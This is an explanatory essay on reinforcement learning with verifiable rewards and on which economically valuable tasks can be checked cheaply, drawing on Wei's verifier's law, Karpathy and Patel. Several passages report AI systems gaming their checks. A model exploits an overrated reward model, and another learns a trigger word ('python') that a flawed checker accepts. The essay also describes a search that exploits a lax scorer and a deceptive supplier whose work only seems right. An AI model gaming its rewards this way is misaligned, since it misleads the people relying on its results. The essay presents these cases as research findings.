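# Which economically valuable tasks can be checked cheaply and automatically

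## How a model learns from checked answers

A developer first trains a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, until the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. The developer then trains it further to make it useful. An increasingly important part of this further training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check of the result rather than from human preference, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method famous two months later. RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models, according to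 *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

RLVR works only where a check exists. This limit leads to what the AI researcher Jason Wei calls verifier's law, the claim that AI first masters work that is easy to check. If he is right, knowing which economically valuable tasks a machine can check cheaply would help predict which jobs AI will change soonest.

### One training step

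Practitioners package each task as an environment, which consists of a starting state, the actions the model may take, and a verifier. The verifier (or check) is any procedure that gives an attempt a verdict or a score, such as an answer key, a suite of tests for a program, a proof checker or another trained model. For a math contest problem, the environment is little more than the question and the right answer. For office work, it may be an imitation of a commercial website on which the model has to place an order or update a record. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis puts the usual price of such an imitation at about $20,000 per site, which the buyer pays once and can spread over later models. Environments for mathematics and coding came first, and the research group Epoch AI reports significant growth since then in environments for office workflows such as filing reports and editing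 spreadsheets.

In a training step, the program picks a task and has the model attempt it several times. The attempts differ because the model samples its words partly at random. Each attempt, or rollout, runs from the starting state to a result, which the verifier scores as 1 or 0. The program then compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word choices in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

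Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, so each passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. These numbers, called advantages, set the direction and strength of the adjustment. They always sum to zero within a group of attempts, and the rarer a success is, the more strongly training adjusts the model towards it.

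| Passes out of 8 | Mean score | Each passing attempt | Each failing attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

The comparison with the group average comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek's researchers proposed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trained a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead. The original version also divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this division gives extra weight to questions that nearly every attempt passes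 or nearly every attempt fails, and they dropped it.

In this basic form, each attempt has a single advantage, so training reinforces every word of a passing attempt equally, including wrong turns that the model later corrected. A right answer reached by bad reasoning gets full credit. Many repetitions make up for this coarse signal. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek based the reward on the correctness of the final answer and the layout of the response, and left the reasoning unconstrained.

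### When every attempt gets the same score

In the first and last rows of the table, all eight attempts get the same score, either 0 because they all fail or 1 because they all pass. The mean equals that score, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task, even though the attempts used computing time.

On hard tasks, all the attempts in a group often get the same score. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards every group with a uniform score and draws new tasks until the batch is full. Of the changes the paper added one after another to plain GRPO, this brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50% on AIME. But the discarded groups include the hardest tasks, where the model has most to learn, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out. That paper instead gives hard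 tasks more attempts. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails them all falls from 92% to 53%, but this takes eight times as much compute.

Repeated attempts at a task don't help a model that never succeeds at it. Liu and colleagues make this point about the models that go into RL, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives it mathematically. In the derivation, a kind of solution that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so RLVR can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. The derivation treats each task in isolation, so it leaves open how far practice on easier tasks can raise the success rate on a harder one above zero.

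### Imitation and preference

Two older sources of training signal don't need a check. One is imitation (supervised fine-tuning), in which people write good responses and training makes the model more likely to produce them. It works for anything a person can demonstrate, such as a legal memo or an equation, even if the model has never succeeded at the task. But every example requires skilled labour. DeepSeek's researchers argue that imitation also limits the model to the level of the people it copies. They also think written solutions are often poor lessons because their writers leave out the backtracking and re-checking that led to the answer.

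The second source is human preference. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would choose, and the main model then trains by RL with that prediction as its reward. Choosing the better of two essays takes less skill than writing one, but a developer still has to pay for the comparisons and train the extra model. If training goes on too long, the main model finds responses that the reward model overrates and produces more of them, which is known as reward hacking. Having a model make the comparisons, as DeepSeek did for the 66,000 pairs behind its helpfulness reward, saves money but doesn't fix this problem. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last RL stage, whereas R1-Zero had trained on checked answers for 10,400 steps.

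Developers combine all three signals. Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 first on examples, then on preferences and last on verifiable rewards. In their largest model, the last two stages improved different skills. Preference training raised its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 30.4 to 49.8, while its score on the MATH benchmark fell from 63.4 to 59.9. The RLVR stage then raised the MATH score to 67.3 and barely changed the chat score. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that reasoning models trained with a great deal of RLVR still receive large amounts of preference training.

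### Three uses of a check

A check can provide the reward in training. It can also filter answers once the model is in use, so that the model makes many attempts and the user sees only one that passes. Finally, a person has to check the delivered work to decide whether to pay for it or put it into service. People call a task "easy to check" without saying which of these checks they mean, though one can take much more work than another.

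Answers to contest mathematics problems take almost no effort to check in training, because the developer has the answer key. The DAPO team made checking even easier by having a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was an integer. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. When a user brings a new problem, there is no answer key, and checking a final answer given without its working is nearly as hard as solving the problem, as the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* observes.

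A software training exercise can come with its own tests, but a customer usually brings a description in ordinary language, which someone must first turn into tests. A program can easily check every step of a formal proof, both in training and in use. The person who receives the proof must still judge whether the formal statement captures the problem they had in mind, which Gupta and Joshi list among the things a proof checker cannot certify.

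Conversely, a check that is quick for a person can be too slow for training. Someone who commissions a slogan knows within seconds whether they will accept it. But if that judgment were the training reward, 5.3 million attempts at ten seconds each would occupy one person full-time for more than seven years.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Verifiers can err by accepting a bad result (a false acceptance) or rejecting a good one (a false rejection). In an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), an answer checker that compares text by fixed rules may reject "180 minutes" because the key has "3 hours". A test suite may pass a program that fails on an untested input. The studies that Gupta and Joshi collected suggest that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting and software tests mostly by accepting. At least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept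 are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers and 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. A false rejection in training penalises the model for a good result. Developers also use the same checkers to compute benchmark results, as *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out, so false rejections can make the model look worse than it is.

False acceptances do more harm in a filter when the model is rarely right. Suppose 1% of attempts at a task are right, and a check passes every right attempt and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the check accepts all 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted results are right. Making more attempts doesn't improve that proportion, because right and wrong acceptances grow at the same rate. With a better model that is right half the time, about 95% of the results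 accepted by the same check would be right. For the weaker model to reach even 90%, the check could pass only about one wrong attempt in 900.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming exercises. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the filter, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted, and many of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the researchers also applied a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and it could be zero if the penalty was larger than the value of a working program. Newer models have long overtaken the ones in the study, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic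 and applies to any filter that lets some errors through.

The same check is far better as a training reward than its 17% suggests. Its value for training depends on the gap between the pass rates of right and wrong attempts, here 100% minus 5%, or 0.95. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, training improves the model when this gap is above zero, has no effect at zero and makes the model worse below zero, while the size of the gap mainly affects the speed. With the numbers above, the average score is about 0.06, so a right attempt scores about 0.94 above it and a wrong one, on average, about 0.01 below it. A wrong attempt that passes is strongly reinforced, but similar attempts fail nineteen times out of twenty, and over many steps the penalties outweigh the rewards.

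Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much error a real training run can tolerate. They trained a small model on Python exercises and inverted every verdict in a random share of groups. In the eight-attempt example, an inversion turns +0.75 and −0.25 into −0.75 and +0.25. If a fifth of groups are inverted, their updates cancel those from another fifth, leaving three fifths of the intended effect. At that rate, the model's scores late in training stayed within about one percentage point of those from training without inverted verdicts, though the margin of error allows for a loss of nearly three points. Errors in individual attempts did more damage, with a 10% rate lowering scores by roughly four points, though this result comes from only one or two runs per model.

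These results depend on the checker's errors being random. If the checker accepts wrong answers that contain a trigger the model can learn to produce, each acceptance makes the model more likely to produce that trigger again. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this matters more than how often the checker errs. In one controlled arithmetic experiment in their survey, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". After training, 0.6% of the model's answers were right, compared with 85.6% when the checker didn't have this flaw. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

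## The asymmetry of verification and verifier's law

Jason Wei set out verifier's law in a short July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts by observing that solving a task and checking a proposed solution can take very different amounts of effort. Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. Either solving or checking can take more effort, depending on the task.

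Many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid only means looking for repeats in each row, column and box. Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks take about as much effort to check as to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers means working through 900 columns, and so does checking the total. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. An essay full of factual claims can take longer to fact-check than to write. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence (Wei's example is eating only bison and broccoli), but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general.

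### The law and its five properties

Wei states the law in two sentences. The first is that how easily a developer can train AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". The second is that AI will solve all tasks that are "possible to solve and easy to verify". He then names five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
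- Scalable to verify: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

One person can judge a slogan quickly, but that check doesn't scale, while a simulation that takes an hour can run on a thousand machines at once. A check can also be noisy even when everyone agrees on the goal. Everyone may agree that a good diet lengthens lives, yet a bad diet can do better in a small trial by chance.

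The table applies the five properties to three tasks. The hexagon problem is Wei's own example of a task that has them all.

| Property | Finding the prime factors of a large number | Fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon | Finding a diet that improves public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Partly: people value different benefits |
| Fast | Yes | Yes | No: a trial takes years |
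| Scalable | Yes | Yes | No: each diet needs its own volunteers |
| Low noise | Yes | Yes | No: health varies for many other reasons |
| Continuous reward | No | Yes | Yes, once there are results |

Wei notes that most benchmarks lack the fifth property because each answer is either right or wrong, but that averaging over many questions produces a continuous score. For example, a model that goes from 120 right answers in 1,000 to 130 has measurably improved. But the average only helps if the model gets some questions right.

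### Factoring as the pure case

Factoring is an extreme case of a task that is hard to do and easy to check. RSA encryption, which secures many online systems, depends on the fact that a computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, while nobody has published a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. In 1991, the company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of such products as a challenge, as Hall recounts in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*

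The factoring record had stood since 2020 until two engineers, with the help of AI agents, broke it twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the startup Cognition factored the 260-digit number RSA-260. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to factor RSA-896, which has 270 decimal digits (896 in binary). *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, estimates that RSA-896 required about 30 years of work on one graphics processor (GPU), which Weis spread over up to 2,048 GPUs for ten days.

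Checking the factorization of RSA-896 takes one multiplication. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two factors, each 135 digits long, and a reader can check the last few digits of their product by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

Lu used the general number field sieve, a known algorithm that collects billions of numerical relations and combines them to find the factors. According to kjfriedo's report on the Czech technology site Root.cz, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Cognition's Devin agents helped write and tune the code that ran this algorithm on GPUs. The computation cost the equivalent of about $414,000, and Lu estimates that he cut the practical cost of its longest stage roughly tenfold. A wrong guess at a factor gives almost no hint of how to improve it, but a change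 to the code gets a graded result, because the running time shows which version is better. The agents were therefore working on a task that had the fifth property, even though factoring itself lacks it.

### Preparing a check in advance

Someone can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics contest and the test cases for a programming exercise. Reading code to find errors is tedious, but running a thorough set of tests takes seconds. Sometimes preparation helps only with some answers. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous players is enough to check common answers, but someone still has to look up an obscure one.

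This preparation is worthwhile only if the model makes many attempts. Suppose an expert spends five hours solving a problem, and a program then compares each of the model's attempts with the expert's answer. Over 1,000 attempts, the expert's time comes to 18 seconds per attempt. A developer who wanted only the answer to that problem would have no reason to run the model, because the expert has already found it.

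An answer key is therefore useful for training or testing a model, but it can't help with a problem that nobody has solved. *Rethinking Verifiability* separates problems that need such "privileged information" from problems that anyone can check without it. Checking an answer to a contest question usually requires the key, but checking a factorization doesn't. Whoever created RSA-896 started from its two primes, but nobody needed their help to check Weis's answer.

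*Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that a model without an answer key can partly compensate by writing its own tests from the user's instructions or by separating out parts of the problem that have strong checks. But if the model misunderstands the instructions, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding as its solution.

The solver can also supply evidence that makes an answer easy to check. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes mathematical certificates of this kind, including some for linear programming, a method that businesses use to plan production. Suppose a workshop has four hours for carpentry and five for painting. A chair takes one hour of carpentry and two of painting, a table takes two of carpentry and one of painting, and both earn the same profit. A solver proposes making two chairs and one table, which uses all nine hours. The solver can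 prove that no plan earns more by pointing out that every item takes three hours in total, so nine hours can't produce more than three items. The customer can check this proof without trying any other plan.

Cook notes that it is usually harder to show that no solution exists than to show that one does. Someone who has solved a puzzle can present the solution, but someone who thinks the puzzle is impossible has to explain why further searching would fail, and there isn't always a short explanation.

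### Searching for one valuable answer

When anyone can check a solution without an answer key, a developer can search for an answer that nobody has yet. Google's AlphaEvolve does this by having a language model propose solutions and a program score each one. The system then gives promising candidates back to the model to use in its next proposals. For the hexagon problem, a candidate describes where each of the 11 small hexagons goes and how far to rotate it. The scoring program checks that none of them overlap and calculates the size of the outer hexagon, so even a slight improvement changes the score.

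RLVR changes the model so that it does better on later problems. AlphaEvolve's loop instead improves a collection of candidate solutions, and the user wants the best candidate at the end.

Machine learning researchers already know the answers to their training problems, so they normally test a model on problems it didn't see in training to find out whether the skill carries over. Wei points out that this concern doesn't apply to a valuable unsolved problem, where the goal is to solve that one problem. The same problem can serve as both training and test, even if the search discovers nothing that applies elsewhere.

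The drawback is that no fresh problems can expose a fault in the scoring program. If the program ignored overlaps smaller than a thousandth of a unit, the search could reach the top score with a layout full of tiny overlaps. To catch this, the developer would have to inspect that layout or check it with a stricter program.

### Testing the argument for the law

Wei begins his argument with the history of deep learning, in which researchers have been able to optimise virtually anything they could measure. That is broadly true of the scores themselves, but a model can raise its score without getting better at the task, as happens in reward hacking. To rule those cases out, Wei's low-noise property has to require that the score stay close to what people want even while training pushes the model to raise it, and many measures don't meet that standard.

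He then treats being able to check solutions as equivalent to being able to build a training environment. But an environment also needs a model that sometimes succeeds and a cheap way to start again after each attempt. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy includes the latter among his own conditions. For example, a rocket launch clearly succeeds or fails within minutes, but every failed attempt destroys a rocket.

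Wei's most basic reason for the law is that a neural network learns most when it can make many updates, each with plenty of signal. This fits how RLVR works, but the five properties don't seem equally important. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned mathematics from right-or-wrong grades, without a continuous reward for any single answer. Plesner and colleagues showed that training can also tolerate some kinds of noise. Wei doesn't say how much each property counts, so it is hard to rank a task that lacks speed against one that lacks objective truth.

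Read literally, "proportional" would mean that a task twice as verifiable is twice as easy to train on, but Wei gives no units or measurements for either quantity. Even the weaker claim that more verifiable tasks are easier to train on holds only if other things are equal. For example, the same multiplication can check both a product of two primes and a proposed pair of factors. A computer can easily multiply two large primes, but recovering them from their product can be infeasible.

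As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This is weak support, because researchers choose benchmark tasks partly for being easy to score. Wei says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Suppose 95 of 100 benchmarks are easy to check, and AI solves 80% of those and 80% of the rest. It will have solved 76 that are easy to check and four that aren't, so 95% of the solved benchmarks will be easy to check even though this had no effect on whether AI solved them. Some benchmark tests also accept faulty work, so a high score can overstate what a model can do. A better test of verifier's law would compare tasks that differ in how easy they are to check but are otherwise alike.

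The law's second sentence is hard to prove wrong, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve" and sets no date. If AI hasn't solved some easily checked task, a defender of the law can answer that the task is impossible or that AI will solve it later. RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number of a size still in everyday use, certainly has two prime factors. But with the number field sieve, finding them would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, by the estimate in *Is RSA broken?*

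Better factoring methods may exist. Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys, though 2,048-bit keys remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI lab had a fast, practical method for factoring large numbers in general, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected them (EconoTimes, 2026, *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method*). Until someone finds such a method or proves that none exists, it is unclear whether verifier's law predicts that AI will factor RSA-2048.

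Elsewhere in the essay, Wei predicts more definitely that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved in the next few years. The word "solvable" still makes the prediction hard to refute, but it now has a rough deadline. Meanwhile, AI has reportedly helped solve famous problems that lack the fifth property. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is either right or wrong. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) mentions that the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude.

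### Is checking usually easier than solving?

Wei's own diet example shows that checking can be harder than solving. How much paid work his law covers therefore depends on how often checking is easier, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks people overestimate.

One of his arguments uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. So it can be much easier to produce something with a property than to check whether an arbitrary thing has it.

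Commenters replied that customers rarely have to judge arbitrary things. A customer who asks for a program that stops, and receives one too tangled to understand, can send it back and ask for a simpler one or for a proof. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high doesn't need a precise instrument when the pile measures 6.0000001 inches, because they can ask for a taller pile.

That works as long as the customer recognises the doubtful cases. A supplier who wants to deceive will look for work that seems clearly right but isn't. In software security, people can usually confirm a flaw quickly once someone has pointed it out, so one AI system could help people check the work of another. Confirming that no flaws remain is much harder. People also can't easily tell how often they miss flaws, because they don't notice the ones that fool them.

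*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) uses household purchases to argue that checking is often hard. Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who he believes considers checking generally easy and so expects people to be able to delegate important research to AI. Wentworth expects that thorough research into almost anything he has bought for his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, would reveal a fault that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice such faults and buy the products anyway, so manufacturers have little reason to improve them.

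One commenter objected that enough research would turn up possible improvements to almost anything, so what matters is how much research it takes. A buyer with little time can still benefit from a product that isn't the best possible. The same commenter said that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed merits they hadn't noticed, and that civilisation depends on people relying on work they couldn't do themselves. Another thought the difficulty of checking varied by field, and that an air conditioner was plausibly much harder to check than a mathematical proof. Wentworth thought his view could be tested, but that it would take a lot of work because someone would have to research many unrelated products in depth. Without such a survey, his argument makes unnoticed faults plausible but can't show that most products have them.

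When asked about the mathematical theory of checking, Wentworth gave the example of choosing a refrigerator. He couldn't write a test for whether a refrigerator was the best one for him by his own long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough. Even a formal proof wouldn't settle it, since he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about him were right. A commenter replied that the problem is too loosely defined to count as hard in the mathematical sense. Either way, someone training a model to choose refrigerators has no objective truth to check its choices against, and more computing power won't supply one.

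Wentworth also describes a product that works only if all 100 people building it do their jobs correctly. Its failure is clear but gives little information about any one person's work. A worker who made one connector, for example, may be unable to find out whether it caused the failure.

These examples also complicate Wei's claim that anyone can quickly check a website like Instagram. A visitor can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords. A model rewarded only on visitors' judgments could leave the leak in place and still receive full reward.

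## Why a task must also be cheap to repeat

Training is expensive if each attempt is expensive, even when the check is cheap. The developer pays for each attempt, the check and the reset afterward. Wei's five properties concern only the check, so a task could have all five even if a single attempt took a month.

Andrej Karpathy's November 2025 essay *Verifiability* covers attempts as well as checking. Karpathy compares AI with the spread of computers in the 1980s, when the best way to predict which jobs computers would take over was to ask whether a programmer could write down the rules for the work, as with typing, bookkeeping or calculation by hand. To train a neural network, a developer instead sets an objective, and an automatic search adjusts the network until it does well on it. Karpathy argues that the question to ask now is whether a machine can verify the result.

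By "verifiable" he means that AI can practise the task, which takes an environment with three features:

- Resettable: the model can start a new attempt.
- Efficient: the model can make a lot of attempts.
- Rewardable: an automatic process can score any attempt.

Only the last of these is a check in the ordinary sense. When a task falls short, Karpathy thinks developers must hope that skills carry over from other tasks, or use weaker methods such as imitation.

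### Starting from the same place

A reset also lets every attempt start from the same conditions. This matters because RLVR compares attempts at the same task and treats any difference in score as a result of what the model did. Suppose eight copies of a model each try to buy a lamp from a live shop that has three in stock. The fastest three succeed and the other five fail, even if all eight did everything right. Training then reinforces the three successes and penalises the five failures, though the difference may have been luck. If each copy had its own identical shop, all eight would pass and training would rightly change nothing.

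The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), argues that "grindability" matters as much as verifiability. A task is grindable if a developer can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that always responds to the same action in the same way and can return to the same state. Coding is grindable because a developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project with a feature missing and have the model attempt the feature in each one. A court case or an election isn't grindable, even if its result is clear, because a developer can't rerun it from the same state.

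### The computer-use puzzle

Patel's test case is computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It is easy to check whether an order went through or a tax return was submitted, yet he thought computer use had improved much more slowly than coding and mathematics. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Patel in a 2025 interview that he had expected models to be a little better at it by then, though he called this a temporary lapse.

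Patel attributes much of the delay to how hard it is for models to practise. A thousand copies of a model can't rehearse the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Developers can build replicas of popular sites, but when he wrote, this took a lot of labour. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a test of computer use, includes 31 self-hosted websites because live ones change their layout, block bots and build up histories that nobody can reproduce.

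Patel concedes that there are other explanations. Models' early training includes far less good visual material than text, and video requires a lot of computation, because one hour takes up about a million tokens (the units, such as word fragments, that a model processes).

He may also overstate how easy computer use is to check. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* is to file an expense claim. The model has to find the right amount among messy receipts, react to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and about 12% of the total score depends on a language model's judgment. The researchers also had to look for loopholes. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route and the program checks only the places along the way, a driving route could pass.

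Scores have risen quickly, on short tasks and long ones:

| Test | Typical task, for a person | Scoring | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 2 minutes | Whole task | GPT-5.2: 47.3% | Claude Fable 5: 86.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours | Whole task | Claude Opus 4.8: 20.6% | Claude Fable 5.1: 41.7% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Not given | Partial credit | Claude Fable 5.1: 83.5% | Claude Fable 5.2: 89.3% |

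People score 72.4% on the short tasks, and GPT-5.4 had already beaten that with 75.0%, according to DevStyler. The 86.0% comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The 41.7% on the long tasks comes from Vellum, but the leaderboard site Steel.dev notes that this run used modified tasks and grading, which may explain part of the rise from 20.6%. The partial-credit scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a model released in November 2026.

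Partial credit makes long tasks look closer to solved than they are. A model that passed each of 27 checkpoints 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all of them in only 58% of attempts. Still, computer use no longer lags as Patel described in June. By September, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, was saying that it had gone from an aspiration in training to something of real daily value (Fortune, 2026).

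Patel had predicted rapid progress once models could write accurate replicas of applications themselves. The rise in scores fits that prediction, but better visual training could also explain it, and a new model usually brings several improvements at once. *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that poor vision isn't the main obstacle on long tasks. It found that models generally operated the controls well but failed because they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user and didn't check their work.

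Long tasks are also slow to repeat. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model takes roughly 40 minutes on each of these tasks. At that speed, a million attempts would take 76 years one after another, or four weeks on a thousand replicas in parallel.

### The cost of a million attempts

Kinds of work differ far more in the cost of practice than in the number of attempts. The prices below are illustrative and exclude the cost of running the model. The last column uses the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made in training.

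| What each attempt requires | Cost per attempt | One million attempts | 5.3 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of software tests | $0.01 | $10,000 | $53,000 |
| An expert's review | $50 | $50 million | $265 million |
| A laboratory experiment | $5,000 | $5 billion | $26.5 billion |

A small company could afford the software tests, but only a few of the largest companies could afford the experiments, which would provide practice at only one kind of experiment.

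For computer use, running the model can be the larger expense. Steel.dev lists an agent from Simular that costs $15.70 per OSWorld 2.0 task, or $15.7 million for a million attempts. A developer training its own model would probably pay less, but long office tasks can still cost far more to practise than short coding exercises, even if the replicas and checks are free.

High costs can still pay off if enough people use the result. In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that a developer trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Over one billion sessions, the $50 million of expert reviews comes to five cents per session.

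The cost per task is much higher for work that only one employer needs. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel objects that the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way and would need another round of training for its next small task. If preparing the training cost $50,000 and the laboratory had 1,000 slides to examine, the preparation alone would cost $50 per slide.

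### Learning from fewer attempts

All these totals assume that the model needs a huge number of attempts. Current models have very low sample efficiency in training, meaning that they need a great deal of data or practice to become competent. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. At 100 trillion, the model gets 500,000 times as much data as the person. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model in RL may try it hundreds or thousands of times.

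Patel argues that evolution can't have given people the equivalent of a trained model at birth, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes and leading models take up terabytes. He accepts that counting everything a person sees, hears and feels could raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Even on the highest count, the model was trained on hundreds of times as many. He also doubts that sensory experience explains human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as anyone else. This shows that people can do without one sense, but not that experience from the others is unimportant.

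Bigger models learn more from the same data, but only up to a point. A formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study gives a model's error in predicting text, L, as

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term A/N^0.34 is about 0.82 times the data term B/D^0.28. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. It would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size alone can't close a gap of thousands or more. The formula describes learning to predict text with the methods of the time, so it doesn't rule out a better method.

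A learner that needed only 1,000 attempts would cut the laboratory bill in the table from $5 billion to $5 million. If it could also identify what went wrong from a single failure, it wouldn't need to compare many attempts from the same starting point, so resets would matter much less. It would still need a check to tell success from failure.

A model would also need data to learn from. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most valuable tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, and that even an enormous gain in sample efficiency is useless without data. For example, the internet is full of advice about raising money for a company but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Reed concludes that models will have to practice by doing real work.

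### Learning on the job

Patel also wants models to learn from their work for customers, which developers mostly don't use to improve them. Models can already learn quickly within a session. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by putting them in unfamiliar games whose rules they have to discover. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and scored 99.9% with OpenAI's setup. With the standard setup it scored 62.7%, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

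But what a model learns this way stays in its working memory for that session, and storing it takes a lot of space. Patel gives the example of Llama 3 70B, an older open model that needs 320 kilobytes per token, so a session of a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes. He therefore looks for ways to move the useful lessons into the model's weights, which are permanent.

One proposal is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model has worked at a company for a week and learned from a colleague's correction that large invoices need a second signature. The developer takes two copies of the model and gives only one the record of that week. The copy without the record processes an invoice, and at each word the training program compares the two copies' predictions and adjusts the uninformed copy to predict more like the informed one. Eventually the uninformed copy asks for the second signature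 without the record.

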